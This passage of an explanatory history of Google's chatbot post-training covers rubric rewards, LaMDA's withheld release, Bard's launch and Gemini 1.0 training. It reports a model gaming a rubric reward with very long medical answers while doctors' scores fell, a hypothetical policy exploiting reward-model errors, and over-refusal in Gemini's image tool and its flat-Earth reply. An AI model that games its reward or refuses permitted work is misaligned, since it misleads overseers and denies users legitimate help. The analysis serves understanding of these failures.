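OpenAI's version is closer to Sparrow. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) broke their policy into simple statements, such as "the reply contains a short apology" or "the reply is judgemental", and had a language model estimate whether each was true. People had to label only 518 replies, compared with more than 14,000 conversations for Sparrow. However, the grader had to be large, as the smallest one they tried was right 44 percent of the time and the largest 94 percent.

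To combine the scores, Mu and colleagues gave each statement a weight and fitted the weights to examples of good and bad replies, so that the total reward would rank the replies correctly. In the rash example, A leads by one preference point and trails by 0.75 on the medical rule. Any weight above 1.33 on that rule would put B ahead, and adding rules that both replies follow equally well would not change that. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness, OpenAI's method scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for training on human feedback.

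Later researchers extended the idea from safety to quality in general. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes training with a rubric, a weighted list of criteria written for each request. For a maths problem with a known answer, the rubric needs only one criterion. When training Gemini 2.5, Google also used a model to grade replies against rubrics.

Most rubric rewards add up the scores, so a reply can make up for one serious failure with many small successes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions, and the model learned to exploit this weakness. Its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on separate criteria written by doctors fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Told only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case,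 one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

The researchers then grouped related criteria and gave credit only if a reply met every criterion in a group and avoided a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the doctors' score to 36.8, still well below that of the untrained model. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further and set the whole reward to zero when a reply failed an essential criterion, a rule similar to LaMDA's safety threshold.

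*From Structure to Validity* (2026) reports that changing how the same criteria were weighted and grouped brought no consistent improvement, and concludes that good criteria matter more. That experiment used rubrics to evaluate replies, not to train a model. Few replies in a fixed collection will exploit a weakness in the formula, but reinforcement learning rewards a model for producing replies that do. DeepMind used slightly different forms of Sparrow's formula to train the model and to choose among eight replies, and averaging the rules was probably a greater risk in training.

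## Deciding when to release, from AI Test Kitchen to Bard

DeepMind did not open Sparrow to the public, and Google had not opened Meena or LaMDA either. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google had already measured many of LaMDA's faults, so it had to decide how many it could accept in a public product.

### Why Google withheld Meena and LaMDA

Daniel De Freitas, who started Meena as a side project, wanted people outside Google to use it. So did Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, the network design behind most language models. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, they pushed Google to give outside researchers access, to build the chatbot into its voice assistant and later to offer a public demo, but executives repeatedly refused. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager on the project until 2020, said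 executives rejected even a limited release because Meena did not meet the safety and fairness standards in Google's 2018 AI principles.

Google also had commercial reasons for caution. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users goaded it into supporting Hitler. Current and former employees told Fox Business that executives feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of parent company Alphabet's nearly $283 billion in revenue in 2022. A Google spokesman instead cited the large gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day.

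LaMDA's test results support the spokesman's statement. In early 2022, about 27 percent of its replies with factual claims had no support from a known source. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users. If each had received one LaMDA reply with factual claims a month, about 134 million of those replies would have lacked support each month.

The public saw LaMDA only in rehearsed examples. At Google's conference in May 2021, chief executive Sundar Pichai played two recorded conversations in which it spoke as Pluto and a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer left late that year, after Pichai had personally asked them to stay but had not promised a release. They founded Character Technologies, whose app lets users chat with characters such as Socrates. Both men returned to Google in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders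 Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025).

### Blake Lemoine's claim

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the Washington Post that LaMDA was sentient. Fortune (2022) reported him saying that if he hadn't known it was a program, he would have taken it for a young child who "happens to know physics". LaMDA had also generated text about its rights and personhood in their conversations. Lemoine had first taken his evidence to vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas and to Jen Gennai, Google's head of responsible innovation, but BigDATAwire (2022) reports that neither agreed with him. Google put him on leave, and Khushi (2022) reported for Reuters that it dismissed him in July for what it called persistent violations of its employment and data security policies.

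Google replied that its ethicists and technologists had reviewed his concerns and found no evidence of sentience and "lots of evidence against it", but its statement did not describe that evidence. Google also told Michigan Public (2022) that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. But a headcount is a poor test of sentience, and at least one senior colleague, Agüera y Arcas, had been impressed. Canal Meio reported that he had just written in the Economist that while talking to LaMDA "I felt the ground shift under my feet".

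A better reason for doubt is that LaMDA would play almost any role a conversation gave it, including Pluto and Mount Everest. It had learned from dialogue written by people, who have feelings and talk about them. A network trained to continue such text would make moving claims of personhood whether or not it was sentient, so Lemoine's transcripts could not settle the question. DeepMind avoided this problem in Sparrow with its rule against claiming feelings.

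The dispute may also have delayed LaMDA's release. Lemoine told Fox Business that Google had considered releasing a version at its May 2022 conference and dropped the plan after his conclusions caused controversy inside the company. Fox Business cites no other source for this claim.

### Three demos in AI Test Kitchen

At that conference, Google announced AI Test Kitchen, a phone app for trying out an improved model called LaMDA 2. In his keynote, Pichai (2022) said that testing by thousands of employees had reduced LaMDA's inaccurate and offensive replies, and that Google now needed feedback from a broader audience. Ghahramani (2022) wrote in *Understanding the world through language* that Google would open the app gradually to small groups. Quartz reported that the first users would be invited academics, researchers and policymakers. Later that year, the public could join a waiting list.

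AI Test Kitchen offered three demos. In "Imagine It", the user named a place and LaMDA described it. "List It" broke a goal into smaller tasks. In "Talk About It (Dogs Edition)", LaMDA played the part of a tennis ball and was meant to keep the conversation on dogs. When the app became available in New Zealand in October 2022, Google (2022) said it had added several layers of protection because expert testers had found that LaMDA could still stereotype people by gender or culture. LaMDA also had trouble telling harmless messages from hostile ones and sometimes failed to answer when a message contained certain terms.

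A reporter for Gizmodo Australia tried all three demos and described how much each let a user type. The following table lists the probable benefit and drawback of each restriction.

| Restriction | What it guarded against | What Google could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Misuse on a large scale before Google could fix faults | How people behave who would never sign up for a test |
| One typed prompt in Imagine It, then a choice of suggestions | Users steering a story towards harmful content | What people would ask next |
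| Only dogs in Talk About It | Conversations about health, politics or violence | How often LaMDA went wrong on those subjects |
| An end to the dog conversation after five or six messages | Gradual manipulation of the model | Which faults appear only in long conversations |
| Filters for forbidden words and phrases | Familiar kinds of abuse | How users would have rated the blocked replies |

The restrictions did not always work. The reporter asked List It whether Donald Trump paid taxes, and got the tennis ball character to say it was a dog.

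AI Test Kitchen users could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue. These labels don't record whether an answer was useful. Users also had to notice an error to label it "untrue", and people who ask a factual question usually don't know the answer. Google could therefore learn a good deal from the ratings about whether LaMDA was polite and stayed on topic, but much less about how well it would work as a source of information, which is how many people would use Bard.

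### The response to ChatGPT

ChatGPT had no such restrictions on subject. According to the encyclopedia article *Bard (chatbot)*, Google employees asked at a company meeting whether LaMDA had been a missed opportunity. Pichai and Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, answered that moving too quickly was a "reputational risk" for a company so much larger than OpenAI.

By December 2022, however, Google's leaders had declared a "code red". *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation carried in Insurance Journal, draws on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees to describe what followed. Leaders decided that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an "experiment". Google scored products in several categories before release, and Gennai told her reviewers that Google might have to lower some of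 the required scores. Child safety would still require 100 percent. For fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she suggested that 80 or 85 percent might be enough, instead of 99.

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft presented a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. In *An important next step on our AI journey*, Pichai (2023) said "trusted testers" would use Bard first and the public would follow within weeks. Bard would run on a much smaller version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. But the LaMDA team had found in tests that smaller versions gave less sensible responses, and Pichai did not say how small this one was.

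The announcement included an animation of Bard explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Bard incorrectly suggested that the telescope had taken the "very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Astronomers using the Very Large Telescope in Chile had photographed such a planet in 2004.

On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 percent, and the company lost $100 billion in market value. Coulter and Bensinger, in *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad*, attributed the fall partly to Bard's error and partly to a Google event in Paris that day that had failed to impress investors, who were already worried about Microsoft.

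Bard made the mistake, but people at Google chose that answer for an advertisement and published it without checking it adequately. A single search would have revealed the earlier photograph.

### Opening Bard to the public

On 21 March Google began admitting people in the United States and the United Kingdom to Bard from a waiting list. The launch post, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023), warned that Bard could repeat stereotypes and state false information with confidence. It gave the example of Bard getting a houseplant's scientific name wrong.

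Google limited the number of exchanges in a Bard conversation, as it had in AI Test Kitchen, but users could now ask about anything. Bard often offered several drafts of a reply, whereas LaMDA had shown only the top-ranked one. A "Google it" button suggested searches for checking an answer. Users had to pick the best draft and find the evidence themselves. The National (2023) noted that Bard was very limited in citing its sources, although Google's researchers had trained LaMDA to link to the pages it used.

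Pichai told employees in an email, quoted by The National, that "Things will go wrong", but that user feedback was critical to improving Bard. That feedback mattered because AI Test Kitchen could not have shown what people would ask a general chatbot. A week after Bard opened, Fortune (2023) gave it practice maths questions for the SAT, the American college entrance exam, and it got between 50 and 75 percent of them wrong. Some of its answers were not among the multiple-choice options, and sometimes it answered correctly when asked again.

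### The overruled risk review

In April, a Bloomberg investigation reported that Google had asked employees to try Bard before the launch, and that one of them called it "a pathological liar". Another said its advice on landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving could cause serious injury or death. In February, an employee wrote in an internal message, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

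In March, members of Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation concluding that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled it. Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with more training, stronger guardrails and disclaimers. The two accounts are partly compatible, but Gennai did not say in her statement whether the leaders learned that her reviewers had opposed the launch. Google told Bloomberg that responsible AI remained a top priority. Some employees thought the checks had been sufficient and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

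There is good evidence that competition changed Google's decision to release. Google had withheld LaMDA for two years, then released a smaller version four months after ChatGPT appeared. The company told Fox Business that it often reassesses its conditions for release and that, because of the excitement about chatbots, it wanted testers to have Bard even if it was not perfect. *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* also reports unease among staff about the lower standards applied to Bard.

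Whether haste caused the faults themselves is less clear. LaMDA's researchers had measured its unsupported claims more than a year before Bard opened, before any rush to compete with ChatGPT. A lower standard for fairness would not explain wrong answers about diving or telescopes. Microsoft's preview of Bing also contained factual errors that February, which suggests that the problem was common to language models, although Microsoft was under the same competitive pressure. More testing would have given Google a chance to block the most dangerous answers, such as those about landing a plane, but it would not have made a small version of LaMDA reliable.

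### Four models under one name

Google replaced Bard's model several times without changing the product's name, so reviews of Bard from March and December 2023 describe very different systems.

| Date | Model | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | A small LaMDA | Several drafts, "Google it" button |
| 31 March 2023 | LaMDA with advances from PaLM | Better at multi-step maths |
| 10 May 2023 | PaLM 2 | No waiting list, more than 180 countries |
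| 7 June 2023 | PaLM 2 | Runs code for calculations |
| 19 September 2023 | PaLM 2 | Extensions, automatic checking of answers |
| 6 December 2023 | Gemini Pro | A version tuned for Bard, in English at first |

Bard's first upgrade came ten days after the opening. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google had incorporated "some of the advances" developed in PaLM to improve maths and logic, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates Bard to improve math, logic responses*. It is unclear from his wording whether PaLM now generated some of the answers or had only been used to improve LaMDA. Tom's Guide's *Google Bard launches ‘Experiment updates’* describes the change as an integration of the two models. The upgrade appeared in Bard's first public list of updates, dated 10 April. In May, Google moved Bard to PaLM 2, a newer model trained on more mathematics, code and non-English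 text.

Even an improved language model can get arithmetic wrong, because it predicts digits the way it predicts words. Krawczyk and Subramanya (2023) introduced a remedy called implicit code execution in *Bard is getting better at logic and reasoning*. One of their examples is finding the prime factors of 15,683,615. Bard must first recognise that the question needs a calculation. It then writes a short program that tries dividing the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on, runs it in the background, and uses the result (5, 151 and 20,773) in its reply. The same method helps Bard reverse a word such as "Lollipop", which is hard for a model that reads fragments of words instead of single letters.

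Google reported that this improved accuracy on its internal sets of computation problems by about 30 percent. It did not specify in the post whether this was a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. If Bard had previously solved half of the problems, it would now solve 65 percent in the first case and 80 percent in the second. Krawczyk and Subramanya added that Bard might still write no program, write a faulty one or leave the result out of its reply.

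This improvement is some evidence that Google released Bard too early. It arrived 11 weeks after the launch, and LaMDA's researchers had connected their model to a calculator more than a year before. A short delay would have spared users some of the wrong calculations, though not the mistakes Bard made by misunderstanding a problem.

In September Google added extensions, which let Bard retrieve information from services such as Gmail, Google Drive, Maps and YouTube. If a user asked when a friend's flight landed, Bard could search the user's email for the flight number and look up the arrival time. LaMDA had also used external tools to look up information.

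That month, the "Google it" button, which had previously only suggested searches, also began comparing an answer's statements with web pages. It highlighted a statement in green if Search found similar content, and in orange if Search found different content or nothing relevant. Unlike GopherCite, Bard looked for this evidence only if the user pressed the button. As with GopherCite's quotes, a green highlight did not guarantee that a statement was true.

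In December, Google moved Bard from PaLM 2 to Gemini Pro, part of the first generation of models built by the merged laboratory. On 8 February 2024, it renamed the chatbot Gemini, after its underlying models.

### The pause on images of people

A week before the renaming, Google had enabled the chatbot to generate images, including images of people. On 21 February users began posting images that showed historical figures, including America's Founding Fathers, as people of colour. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke", and Google paused the feature the next day, according to Morris (2024) in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*.

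Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure on 23 February. The chatbot used a separate image model called Imagen 2, which Google had tuned to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people. Google also wanted variety. As Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, put it, someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want to see people of only one ethnicity. He gave two causes:

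- The tuning for variety did not allow for requests where variety was clearly wrong.
- Over time, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

Three requests illustrate the first fault. "A football player" leaves ethnicity open, so a range of people is reasonable. "A white veterinarian with a dog", one of Raghavan's examples, specifies it. "The signing of the Declaration of Independence" doesn't mention ethnicity, but the people who were there are known from history. A system that varies ethnicity whenever the user doesn't specify it will get the first two requests right and the third wrong. Raghavan did not say whether "tuning" meant training the image model or adding words to users' requests, and either could cause this error.

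The second fault is over-refusal. Sparrow had also mistakenly declined to write a poem, but Gemini's refusals could look political if it drew one group of people and not another. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to show any particular group.

The case for blaming Google's release process is stronger for the image fault than for Bard's false statements. Making a language model truthful was an unsolved research problem, but a few dozen requests for historical images would have exposed this fault, and users found it within three weeks. Google had also chosen the tuning that caused it. In a memo to employees quoted by Michigan Public (2024), Pichai promised structural changes and "improved launch processes, robust evals and red-teaming", which implies that the existing checks were inadequate.

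A former employee quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google employee* said that staff had to launch products to be promoted, and that product teams could refuse reviewers' requests to test for fairness. This is one anonymous account, but it agrees with Bloomberg's report from the year before that ethics reviews of Google's products were almost entirely voluntary. If both are right, more time alone might not have prevented the failure, because a team could have skipped the tests even with a later deadline.

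Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. Google began to restore the generation of images of people in August 2024, six months after the pause, with a newer image model, Imagen 3.

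## Combining the stages in one pipeline for Gemini 1.0

In December 2023, Google put Gemini Pro into Bard. Pro was part of the Gemini 1.0 family, in which Ultra was the largest model, Pro was cheaper to run, and Nano was small enough for phones. *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, describes their training, which used most of the methods from the earlier agents: instruction tuning, answers backed by sources, written policies, preference data and reinforcement learning. The team later revised the report to cover Gemini Advanced, a version of the chatbot that ran on Ultra, and some results differ between the two editions.

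### Four stages and a loop

Post-training had four stages:

1. The team collected prompts from contractors, licensed datasets and language models. Some included earlier turns of a conversation.
2. Experts wrote good responses to some of the prompts, or a model drafted them and people revised some of the drafts. The team used these examples for supervised fine-tuning.
3. Raters compared responses to the same prompt and also judged single responses. The team trained a reward model on their judgements.
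4. The team used RLHF to train the model to write responses that the reward model scored highly.

The later stages all use the prompts collected in the first, so a gap in those prompts affects every later stage. If nobody collects prompts about tax, raters never compare answers about tax, and the reward model's scores for such answers are unreliable. The team found that the value of the ratings depended heavily on which prompts it chose and how it sampled the candidate responses. It also found that data quality mattered more than quantity, especially for larger models.

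Google's report on its open models, *Gemma* (2024), indicates that Gemini's reward model used the Bradley–Terry formula, which is Sparrow's formula applied to two replies. A reply that scores $d$ points higher than another wins the comparison with probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$.

The last two stages form a loop. The reward model first learns from responses written before reinforcement learning, which then produces responses unlike any the raters have seen. Suppose the policy starts to end every answer with a list of tips, and this raises its score by 2 points. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will prefer the version with tips 88 percent of the time. If raters shown such pairs prefer the tips only 40 percent of the time, retraining on their ratings changes the score difference from 2 to about −0.4, and the policy no longer gains by adding tips. With further reinforcement learning,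 the policy may exploit some other error, so the team has to keep collecting ratings.

According to the first edition of the report, the reward model gave separate scores for helpfulness, factuality and safety, which the team combined in a weighted sum:

$$R = w_h r_h + w_f r_f + w_s r_s.$$

Google did not publish the weights, but they can change which response wins. Suppose a dangerous response scores 3 for helpfulness, 1 for factuality and −2 for safety, while a cautious one scores 0.5 on each. With equal weights, the dangerous response wins by 2 to 1.5. Doubling the weight on safety makes the cautious one win by 2 to 0. LaMDA's safety threshold had ruled out trading safety for helpfulness. The team also had to balance the reward model's training data between prompts that called for a refusal and prompts that called for help, since too many of either would teach the model to favour that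 kind of response everywhere.

### Separate models for the app and for developers

Google tuned two variants of Gemini from the same pre-trained models. One ran the chatbot, and the other was for developers whose programs use Gemini through an application programming interface (API).

The two groups often want different responses to the same request. Suppose the request is to classify the restaurant review "The soup was cold" as positive or negative. A developer's program may need the single word "negative" and fail if it receives anything else. Someone using the chatbot may prefer a full sentence and an offer to look at more reviews. If raters judged both cases by the same standard, the reward model would favour responses that suit one group but not the other.

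A later update shows how much these needs can differ. In *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits*, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick (2024) announced new Gemini 1.5 models for developers. The models' default outputs were about 5 to 20 percent shorter for tasks such as summarisation. Developers had asked for a more concise style, which also costs them less. Google prepared a separate version of 1.5 Pro, optimised for chat, for its chatbot.

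The revised report on Gemini 1.0 gives factuality scores for the API variant and instruction-following scores for the chatbot variant, so the scores don't all come from the same model.

### Three kinds of factual request

The team trained Gemini to handle three situations. If a user asks for facts without supplying a source, Gemini should answer from memory without inventing anything. If the user supplies a document, the response should stay faithful to it. If the question has no answer, Gemini should say so, which the team calls hedging. For instance, "Which year did Rafael Nadal win Wimbledon in the women's doubles?" has no answer because it rests on a false premise.

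The team wrote supervised examples and ran RLHF for each behaviour, then compared Gemini Pro with a version without training aimed at factuality.

| Test | What it measures | Without factuality training | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering without a source | Responses with factual errors | 6.7% | 3.8% |
| Attributing to a given source | Responses that the source supports | 40.2% | 60.0% |
| Hedging | Unanswerable prompts handled correctly | 0% | 69.3% |

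The team describes the first result as halving the rate of inaccuracy. The rate fell by 43 percent according to the table, and by 57 percent, from 7.9 to 3.4 percent, according to the first edition. Both reductions are well outside the margins of error.

People checked the responses in the first test, but the published score counts only errors. A model could lower its score by giving vaguer answers or leaving out difficult details. LaMDA's researchers had guarded against this by reporting informativeness alongside groundedness. The test also excluded web search, so it measures what the model can recall rather than how accurate a system with search would be.

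The attribution test checks whether the source supports a response, so a faithful summary of a false document passes. A response that repeats one true but irrelevant sentence from the document could also pass, though Google DeepMind's later FACTS Grounding test rejects such responses. After training, two in five of Gemini Pro's responses still failed the attribution test.

Hedging improved the most, but its score is the easiest of the three to misread because every prompt in the test was unanswerable. A model that declined every question would have scored 100 percent. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 questions, of which 50 are unanswerable. At Gemini Pro's rate, it would hedge correctly on about 35 of those 50. If the same training made it decline 4 percent of the other 950, it would withhold 38 answers, and the hedging score would not change. The starting score of exactly 0 also suggests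 that the team may have chosen prompts the earlier version had failed, which would exaggerate the improvement.

### Turning policies into safety examples

For safety, the team listed about 20 types of harm, including hate speech, ungrounded medical advice and suggestions of dangerous behaviour. It then gathered requests likely to provoke each type. Policy experts and engineers wrote some of them based on failures they had observed. Language models generated others from policy instructions and keywords, and automated attacks on Gemini found more.

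Supervised fine-tuning required a good response to each request. People wrote some of these responses, and the team produced others with a method "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. Suppose the request is for a post saying that only fools vote for a certain party. A language model receives the request, a draft response and a passage adapted from Google's content policy, which here tells it to stay neutral on elections. The model reasons about whether the draft complies, revises it and chooses among several candidates. The chosen response becomes a training example.

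Anthropic had also used AI judgements to train its preference model, whereas Google used its policy text mainly to write and select examples. Google trained Gemini's reward model partly on separate preference data about safety.

New kinds of harmful request appear constantly, and a model that has memorised individual examples may not recognise a variation. The team therefore had models reason about the policy itself during training. It also found that text-only safety examples did not help with harmful requests that combined text and images, so it built a separate dataset for those. For hate speech, the team needed local experts, because the groups targeted in Japan differ from those in the United States.

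In the first edition, the team reported that this method fixed most of the harms it had identified in Gemini Pro's text, with no perceptible loss of helpfulness. It gave no figures for either claim. The revised edition names medical advice and harassment as areas with particular room for improvement. Sparrow's training had also failed to reduce violations of its rule on medical advice. Simple attempts to make early versions of Gemini promote violence or self-harm succeeded, and the team addressed this in later versions.

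A group outside the development team ran some of Google's safety tests. It kept its prompts secret from the developers and gave them only general findings, so they could not tune Gemini to those prompts.

### The flat-Earth website

One example in the report shows a possible downside of safety training. A user asks for help with a website landing page that should state that the Earth is flat, include good imagery and feel credible. An earlier version of Bard, running on PaLM 2, produced the page along with praise for it, including the comment that one paragraph "uses scientific terms to make it seem more credible."

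Gemini Pro did not write the page. It called the request "ethically questionable and highly problematic", recommended NASA's website and advised the user to think critically. It added that a satirical page should have clear disclaimers. Google labels this reply "safer and more helpful".

Gemini's reply is safer if the user wants to mislead people, and Bard's version was poor even for an honest user because it treated the theory as true. But the claim that Gemini's reply is "more helpful" is hard to defend, because a teacher preparing a lesson on misinformation or a film-maker who needs a prop would get a lecture and no page. Gemini's reply acknowledged that the page might be satire, yet it neither asked about the purpose nor offered a draft with a disclaimer. The team writes that a reply like "I cannot help with that" is harmless but not helpful. The example also compares two different base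 models, so the safety training may not account for the whole difference.

### Following every instruction

A request often contains several instructions. For example, "Write to my landlord about the leak, in under 100 words, politely and without mentioning the rent" has four. To test the chatbot on such requests, the team had people check separately whether a response followed each instruction. The team reported the percentage of individual instructions that each model followed and the percentage of responses that followed every instruction in the request.

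If a model follows each instruction with probability $p$, and its mistakes are independent, it follows all $n$ instructions with probability $p^n$. The last column of the table gives this probability for requests with four instructions.

| Model | Individual instructions | All instructions in a request | $p^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2, post-trained | 59.5% | 25.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 77.8% | 38.5% | 36.6% |
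| Gemini Ultra | 87.4% | 54.1% | 58.4% |

Ultra follows about seven in eight individual instructions but still fails to satisfy nearly half of all requests, because a request can contain several instructions and the model must follow all of them. Multiplying the per-instruction rate across four instructions gives $0.874^4 \approx 0.584$, and each further instruction lowers the result.

The formula fits the two Gemini models well but predicts only half of PaLM 2's actual score, probably because the requests varied in how many instructions they contained. A weak model almost never satisfies a request with ten instructions but often satisfies one with a single instruction, which raises its average.

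The score for whole responses is closer to what users experience, since a tenant who asks for a short, polite letter that doesn't mention the rent can't use one that does. Gemini's flat-Earth reply would have scored close to zero on either measure. The improvement over PaLM 2 comes from both a better base model and new post-training, and these results don't show how much each contributed.

### What came from the earlier agents

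The *Gemini* report builds on Google's earlier work, citing LaMDA on balancing several objectives, FLAN on supervised fine-tuning and GopherCite on writing citations. It also cites Sparrow for the set-up of its bias tests. Gemini did much better on these tests, with an average bias score on the BBQ questions that stayed close to zero, compared with Sparrow's 0.10. Gemini's accuracy on most of the bias datasets was near 99 percent, so the team concluded that it needed harder tests.

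For three other parts of the pipeline, the report cites sources other than Google's earlier dialogue agents:

| Part of Gemini 1.0 | Similar work | Source the report cites |
|---|---|---|
| A list of harm types | LaMDA's safety objectives, Sparrow's rules | Google's own policies |
| RLHF for safety | Sparrow | Anthropic's work on RLHF |
| Revising responses under written principles | Constitutional AI | Constitutional AI |

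Sparrow is the most obvious predecessor for training against separate harms, but the Gemini report credits Anthropic's research for both RLHF and policy-guided revision. Google could have developed its list of harms from its other products' content policies, without using Sparrow's rules.

The list of contributors also provides some evidence of a link to earlier systems. Amelia Glaese, the first author of the Sparrow paper, led the work on human data for Gemini. Andrew Dai, a co-author of the FLAN paper, co-led the work on data, and Heng-Tze Cheng, a co-author of the LaMDA paper, co-led research for the app. Their knowledge very likely shaped Gemini, but a shared author does not prove that a particular method came from an earlier system.

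### The people who rate the responses

Throughout this process, people write examples, compare responses and check facts, and many of them work for outside contractors. In July 2023, five months before Gemini's release, Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on internal documents that showed Bard's raters were given convoluted instructions and as little as three minutes to check an answer. OnLabor (2023) adds that some raters earned as little as $14 an hour and had to judge answers about drug doses and state laws without the background or time to check them. KQED reported that Google raters at one contractor, Appen, could work no more than 29 hours a week, which left them without health insurance or sick leave.

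Ed Stackhouse, a rater at Appen, warned the US Congress in May 2023 that the pace could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Google replied that it did not employ the raters and that its suppliers set their pay, hours and tasks, according to TechHQ's *Questionable ethics behind the training of the Google Bard AI*.

The Gemini Team writes that its contracts require suppliers to pay at least a local living wage. This requirement covers pay but not the time allowed for each task, which affects the model more. A rater with no medical training who has three minutes to compare two answers recommending different doses of a medicine will probably choose the one that sounds more authoritative, and RLHF then makes such answers more common. It is unknown how much these conditions harmed Bard or Gemini, partly because, as TechHQ reported, the raters did not know where their feedback went.

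Complaints continued after Gemini's release. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation into GlobalLogic, a contractor whose raters worked on Gemini. One rater described choosing the response that better followed Google's guidelines, then marking any violations. She sometimes also had to try to stump the model. The investigation also reports that tightening constraints led a rater to doubt the quality of her work, and therefore the reliability of the AI. The Nation (2025) published an estimate that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 such workers. According to an AFP article that Casilli reproduced in *New Report by AFP*, GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay. The timing alone does not show that the complaints were the reason.

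### What changed with Gemini 1.5

In Gemini 1.5, system instructions, which a developer writes before the conversation begins, took precedence over instructions from users. For example, a tutoring company could write "do not give away the answer", and Gemini was supposed to follow this instruction even when a student begged for the answer.

Google's education researchers tested how to train this behaviour in *LearnLM* (2024). They began every example conversation with a different system instruction describing how the tutor in that conversation behaved. Vague instructions did harm because they did not help the model predict the tutor's next reply, so it learned to ignore them. Supervised fine-tuning made the model somewhat better at following instructions, but RLHF was much more effective. In a long conversation, two replies may both seem to follow an instruction, and comparing them records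 which one follows it better.

The researchers had previously fine-tuned a finished Gemini model for teaching. For LearnLM, they instead mixed their data into Gemini's own supervised, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages, so that the model would learn to teach without losing other skills. The model acted as a tutor only in conversations where the system instructions specified one.

Teaching experts then compared LearnLM with other models in 49 scenarios, using conversations in which other experts had played students. They preferred LearnLM to the original Gemini 1.5 Pro by 13 percent and to OpenAI's GPT-4o by 31 percent. These percentages measure the average strength of preference on a seven-point scale, not the share of comparisons won. Google later put some of the improvements into Gemini 2.0.

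Google also tried to reduce refusals in the September 2024 update of Gemini 1.5. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick promised "less punting" and more helpful responses on many topics, with no change to the content policies. Google stopped applying its adjustable safety filters to the new models by default and let developers decide which to use. Developers who left the filters off therefore relied more on the model's safety training.

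## Choosing an algorithm to learn from preferences, from SLiC-HF to BOND

To train Gemini 1.0, Google trained a reward model on raters' choices and then trained the policy to score well on it. A developer can also leave out the reward model and train the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. This takes less compute, but the policy learns only from replies that someone has already compared. A reward model can score new replies that the policy generates during training, but the policy may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind published methods of both kinds in 2023 and 2024.

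Google and DeepMind researchers tested most of these algorithms on Reddit TL;DR, a dataset of forum posts with short summaries, for which OpenAI had collected human comparisons of summaries. Summaries are easier to judge than long conversations, so good results on them are only moderate evidence that an algorithm will work well for dialogue agents.

### SLiC-HF and the cost of reinforcement learning

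PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, has to keep several models in memory at once, as Sparrow's training did. It also has to generate new replies throughout training, which is slow. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, replaced it with a loss that needs only the policy's own probabilities:

$$L = \max\left(0,\; d - \log P(y^+ \mid x) + \log P(y^- \mid x)\right) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x).$$

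Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the preferred reply, $y^-$ the rejected one and $d$ the margin by which $y^+$ should beat $y^-$. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a good reply $y_{\text{ref}}$. It keeps the policy near its supervised version without keeping a frozen copy in memory.

Suppose $d = 1$ and the log-probabilities are −20 for the preferred reply and −19.5 for the rejected one. The rejected reply is about 1.6 times as probable, and the first term is 1 + 20 − 19.5 = 1.5. Training shifts probability towards the preferred reply until it is about 2.7 times as probable as the other, at which point the first term is zero and the pair has no further effect. The supervised term guards against outcomes such as log-probabilities of −40 and −42, where the first term is also zero but the model has become far less likely to write either reply.

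The team tried two sources of pairs. The direct version used OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries that other models wrote. It was about as simple as fine-tuning, but the policy's summaries kept getting longer during training. In the other version, the supervised model wrote eight summaries of each post, and a ranking model trained on the human comparisons chose between them in a knockout tournament. This version needed a second model, but training was stable.

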